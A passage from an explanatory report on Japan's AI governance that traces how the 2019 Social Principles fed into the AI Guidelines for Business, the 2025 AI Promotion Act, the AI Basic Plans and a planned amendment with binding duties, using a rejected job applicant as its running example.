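Other scholars go further and treat powerful companies as holders of power in their own right. According to Kento Yamamoto (not Tatsuhiko Yamamoto) in *EU の AI 規則案とデジタル立憲主義* (2023), this is a feature of digital constitutionalism, which aims to bring the digital world under constitutional values.

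Tatsuhiko Yamamoto has also tried to reach companies without waiting for a law. He led a project with the electronics company NEC to build privacy, non-discrimination and autonomy into AI systems from the start. The project was meant to produce a checklist for businesses, according to *Review of Check Point List on Implementation of "Human Rights-By-Design" in Society*, a project page from the Keio University Global Research Institute. Such a checklist is much closer to the council's soft law than to the GDPR.

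When they discussed the book, Yokota's colleagues also objected that AI might make decisions under fixed legal rules less arbitrary, since an official who applies such rules is supposed to be impersonal. Yokota replied that some circumstances cannot be turned into numbers, and that people who are missing from the data would lose out. But Yokota also doubted whether the public would support constitutional fairness. People tend to support protection for minorities when they can imagine needing it themselves, and that becomes harder to imagine as personalised information divides them.

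### Why similar wording does not prove influence

Yamamoto's work and the Social Principles both address dignity, profiling and unexplained decisions, but these ideas were already common in government. The Cabinet Office panel of 2016 and 2017 had discussed whether using probabilities to predict and define people's lives might damage their dignity and independence. The panel's excerpts from its discussions show that it had also considered opaque discrimination through profiling. These points are very close to Yamamoto's argument, and the council knew the panel's report.

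The phrase "human dignity and individual autonomy" in the council's July 2018 draft even more closely matches the Conference toward AI Network Society's draft report *報告書2017（案）* (2017), which used the same words. Sudoh chaired both bodies, so the council could easily have taken the phrase from there.

Yamamoto could have helped spread these ideas before they reached the council, but the wording is not enough to tell whether he did. Finding his more distinctive ideas in the council's final text would be better evidence of his influence, but it does not mention virtual slums, segments or a right to start again.

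Yamamoto had opportunities to talk to council members. Four of them, Ohya, Hirano, Nakagawa and Hori, were at the subcommittee meeting he attended on 3 July 2018, two days before the council discussed its first draft. The minutes record comments by Ohya and Nakagawa, but none by Yamamoto.

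## How the principles were used in later Japanese rules

The Social Principles have influenced Japanese guidelines for companies much more than Japanese law. The government still cites them as a goal, and two ministries based detailed advice for businesses on them. But the AI law that parliament passed in 2025 gives the student in Yamamoto's story no new right against an employer or a bank.

A later text can cite the principles, repeat their wording, turn them into practical steps or make them a legal duty. The student can enforce them only in the last case.

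### The OECD and G20 principles

The OECD adopted its recommendation on AI in May 2019, two months after the Japanese government adopted the Social Principles. In June, G20 ministers meeting in Japan endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD text. The Cabinet Office has since drafted an outline of guidance under the 2025 law that describes the Social Principles as the foundation of international norms.

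It is probably too strong to say that Japan's Social Principles shaped the OECD's AI principles, because ideas could have travelled in both directions. Japan took an active part in the OECD's work from 2016, according to Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper for the American think tank CSIS. Sudoh and Hirano sat on the OECD's expert group, but so did members from many other countries. Ichikawa also writes that the Cabinet Office published the Social Principles to address issues surrounding the OECD's principles. Similar wording is not enough to show influence, because G7 ministers had already endorsed "human-centric AI" in 2017.

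### The ministries' guidelines of 2019 and 2022

The communications ministry published its AI Utilization Guidelines in August 2019, five months after the Social Principles. The guidelines developed separately, from the draft principles of the Conference toward AI Network Society. The two texts may still have influenced each other, because Sudoh chaired both the Conference and the body that drafted the Social Principles.

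The economy ministry focused on how companies could put AI principles into practice. Its governance guidelines, which reached version 1.1 in January 2022, describe what the ministry calls agile governance, a cycle in which a company analyses its risks, sets goals, designs a system to meet them, checks the results and revises the goals if necessary. Ichikawa thinks the 2022 guidelines confirmed that Japan had chosen soft law.

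Yamamoto was probably most closely involved in these later rules because he sat on the ministry's expert group, though its roster does not show what he contributed.

It is unclear how many companies followed the guidelines. In late 2022 the ministry was surveying companies to find out, and to learn why some did not use them. By Ichikawa's count, governance took up 2.5% of the sentences in Japan's 2022 AI strategy, compared with 24% in Britain's 2021 strategy.

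### What the council did after 2019

The council continued to meet after finishing the Social Principles. At a meeting on 21 December 2022, Sudoh said that he expected the council's discussions to lead to a policy paper on Japan's basic position on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和4年度 第2回 人間中心のAI社会原則会議 議事要旨*. Yamamoto is not among the 15 chairs and members on the attendance list.

Council members discussed the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding text that the White House had published that October. Two of its five principles concern explanations and the chance to deal with a human instead of a machine. One member thought that letting people opt out of AI could make some services unprofitable. Another thought both principles were necessary because they affect people's rights and futures. The summary does not name the speakers or record any agreement. The council had not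 included a right to a human decision in the Social Principles, and its members still disagreed about it.

If an AI system writes its own algorithms, someone has to prove that they do not discriminate. One member said this requires comparing the results with sensitive information about people, so the council would have to consider how to regulate the use of that information. This is a problem for Yamamoto's proposal to put some data off limits, because a company cannot easily check whether it rejects more people with a certain illness if it is not allowed to know who has the illness. But lawmakers could let companies use such data to check a system while forbidding them to use it in decisions.

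Several members wanted to discuss foundation models, large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. One pointed out that these models had developed rapidly since 2021 but had not yet come up in the international meetings Japan attended. Members also worried about unequal access to AI and about bias in the models.

Other bodies soon took over much of this work. The Cabinet Office set up an AI Strategy Council in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. According to Ichikawa, the council told the communications and economy ministries in June to merge their guidelines and update them for generative AI.

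### The AI Guidelines for Business

The influence of the Social Principles is clearest in the AI Guidelines for Business, the merged text that the two ministries issued in April 2024. Iino explains that the ministries used the principles as the foundation, then added material from foreign guidelines and responses to newer risks.

The guidelines repeat the council's three values as their basic philosophy. The seven principles became ten because the ministries split the principle of fairness, accountability and transparency into three and added safety. The passage on fairness names the same grounds of discrimination as the Social Principles, including race and religion. It adds that companies should consider having a person step in at a suitable point, so that AI does not make the decision alone. This advice is closer to what Yamamoto wanted than anything in the 2019 text.

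This continuity is partly due to the people involved. According to the communications ministry's March 2026 slides, its AI Governance Committee does most of the ministry's work on updates, and the Conference toward AI Network Society, which Sudoh still leads, approves them. The committee's November 2025 roster includes at least six people from the Cabinet Office council: Hirano, Ohya, Ema, Kondo, Nakagawa and Yamakawa.

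Yamamoto, who at some point belonged to a committee of that name, is not on the roster. The communications ministry's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議(第32回) AIガバナンス検討会(第30回) 合同会議 議事概要* (2026) also does not list him among those who attended a joint meeting of the committee and the conference on 12 March 2026. These records do not cover everyone involved, because the economy ministry has its own group working on the guidelines.

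The ministries published the current version of the AI Guidelines for Business, version 1.2, on 31 March 2026. They updated it because of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and physical AI such as robots. The ministries' *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版）概要* (2026) shows that the structure is largely the same, with separate parts for developers, providers and business users.

Another update is due in March 2027. The communications ministry began work on it on 30 October 2026, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (*AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化*, 2026). One proposal is to give AI agents as few permissions as possible and make sure they can be stopped when something goes wrong.

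### What an employer should tell a rejected applicant

The student's case shows how far accountability has developed since 2019, when the council asked only for a suitable explanation.

The ministries chose recruitment as one of their examples for the 2024 guidelines. In it, a company trains an AI system on old application forms and the decisions that recruiters made about them. Recruiters then use the system's output when they screen new applicants. The company is developer, provider and user at once, and each role comes with its own steps:

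- **The development department** should document how it collected and labelled the data and which algorithms it used.
- **The departments that provide the system** should regularly check its results, and the grounds for them, for bias.
- **The recruiters** should exercise reasonable human judgement when they use the output to assess someone, and take responsibility for explaining the result.

The company should also tell people in simple terms how it obtains their data. As far as is reasonable, it should have a contact point for questions, where the student could ask about the rejection.

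This improves on the 2019 text, but the steps are voluntary and many apply only where "reasonable". The guidelines still do not clearly entitle the student to the reasons for the decision. They classify job applicants as non-business users, whom the guidelines do not cover.

Privacy is somewhat different because companies must already obey Japan's data protection law. The guidelines add that companies should publish a privacy policy and respect people's reasonable expectations. These additions are voluntary too.

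### The AI Promotion Act and the plans under it

In February 2024 a Liberal Democratic Party project team proposed firmer rules for the most advanced AI. It outlined a bill that would have required companies to notify the government about advanced systems and report on them. Ichikawa thinks the team mainly wanted to protect Japan from criticism for having inadequate laws. By April, in the party's *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), the team was recommending voluntary measures with only the minimum of binding law.

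The government's AI Strategy Council and its study group on AI law also recommended a combination of existing laws and guidelines, although they noted widespread public unease about AI. Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office.

The Act created an AI Strategic Headquarters under the prime minister and requires the government to draw up a national AI plan. Transparency is among its basic concepts. But the law firm One Asia Lawyers pointed out in August 2026 that only one of the Act's 28 articles, Article 7, has any real application to companies, and that the Act contains no penalties. Under Article 7, companies should cooperate with the government's measures. Under Article 16, the government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give the companies guidance or advice. It could advise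 the student's employer to explain itself, but the employer could refuse without penalty under the Act.

Official guidance under Article 13 followed on 19 December 2025. The Cabinet Office's draft outline cites the Social Principles and has ten headings very similar to those in the AI Guidelines for Business. It also lists accountability as a duty of public bodies, which matters because the council had addressed the Social Principles mainly to those bodies.

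The Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan four days later and a second on 14 July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) cites the Social Principles as a goal to achieve by promoting innovation while reducing risks. It also orders a review of the principles because the government expects AI to change how society works. The review will consider which judgements people should keep making themselves.

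Two other measures in the plan are closer to the student's problem. The government intends to expand advice services for people harmed by AI and to help companies set up ways to handle complaints. It will also keep examining who should be responsible when AI causes damage, a question Ohya had raised at the council's second meeting eight years earlier.

| Document | Link to the Social Principles | Practical steps for companies | Legal duty on companies |
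|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guidelines for Business | Cites them and repeats their values | Detailed | None |
| AI Promotion Act | Shares the aim of transparency | Left to guidance | To cooperate with the government, without penalties |
| Guidance under Article 13 | Cites them in the draft outline | General | None |
| Second AI Basic Plan | Cites them as a goal and orders a review | Mostly measures for ministries | None |

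### The planned change to the Act

The government now wants to add binding duties to the Act. A Cabinet Office working group released an outline on 18 November 2026, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Under the outline, providers of highly capable AI would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The government could recommend action and then order it. A company would face penalties for ignoring an order or breaking its reporting duties, but not simply for developing or using AI.

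The outline covers AI that could contribute to cyberattacks or terrorism, or that could behave unexpectedly and cause serious disruption. It would apply to foreign companies whose services have a certain number of users in Japan. It does not yet specify a performance threshold, penalty amounts or a date for a bill.

These duties would probably not help the student. The working group rejected a general law on all the risks of AI, and left problems in particular fields to existing laws and guidelines. It was also wary of imposing the same duties on companies that merely build someone else's AI into their own services. An employer using a recruitment system would therefore probably have no new duties.

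### Is soft law enough?

Supporters of soft law argue that legislation is too rigid for such a fast-changing technology and would discourage innovation. Ichikawa adds that Japanese companies tend to follow official guidance anyway because of their close relations with the government. The argument about speed is a good one, since the ministries have updated the AI Guidelines for Business every year since 2024, while more than a year passed between the Liberal Democratic Party's outline of a bill and the Act.

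But Ichikawa also accepts that guidelines often do not reach smaller companies and that malicious users will ignore them. According to the working group's outline, some companies, which it does not name, did not cooperate with a government investigation under Article 16. This is stronger evidence against relying on cooperation, because if companies ignore a request under an Act of parliament, some will surely ignore a guideline.

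Even companies disagree about how much law they want. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that Anthropic's Japanese arm told the working group that voluntary efforts were not enough for the most advanced models. Google warned against rigid rules and opposed duties that would apply before a model is released. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, prefers voluntary rules, but its June 2026 comments on the draft plan asked for companies that follow the guidelines to have less liability for any harm as a condition. It argued that they would otherwise have no incentive to comply.

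This would give companies a reason to follow the guidelines, but if a careful company pays less, the victim has to bear more of the loss unless insurance or a public fund covers it. Ohya had warned the council that the public would not accept such an outcome.

The other main objection to soft law is that it gives people no remedy. The guidelines provide none, but people can still sue under ordinary law. A guide published in April 2026 explains how civil liability rules apply to AI, although the business federation thought it had too few examples to be much use. A more basic problem is that the student would need to know how the employer reached its decision to show that it had acted unlawfully, and the employer does not have to explain. For hiring and lending, a binding right to an explanation would therefore help more than another set of principles.

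These documents contain no comment by Yamamoto on the Act or the guidelines, though he may have commented elsewhere. In December 2018 he said a basic law on AI would be the best way to begin a debate about accuracy, privacy and fairness. The AI Promotion Act is a basic law in form, but its main purpose is to promote AI, and it does not resolve the trade-offs between those three aims.
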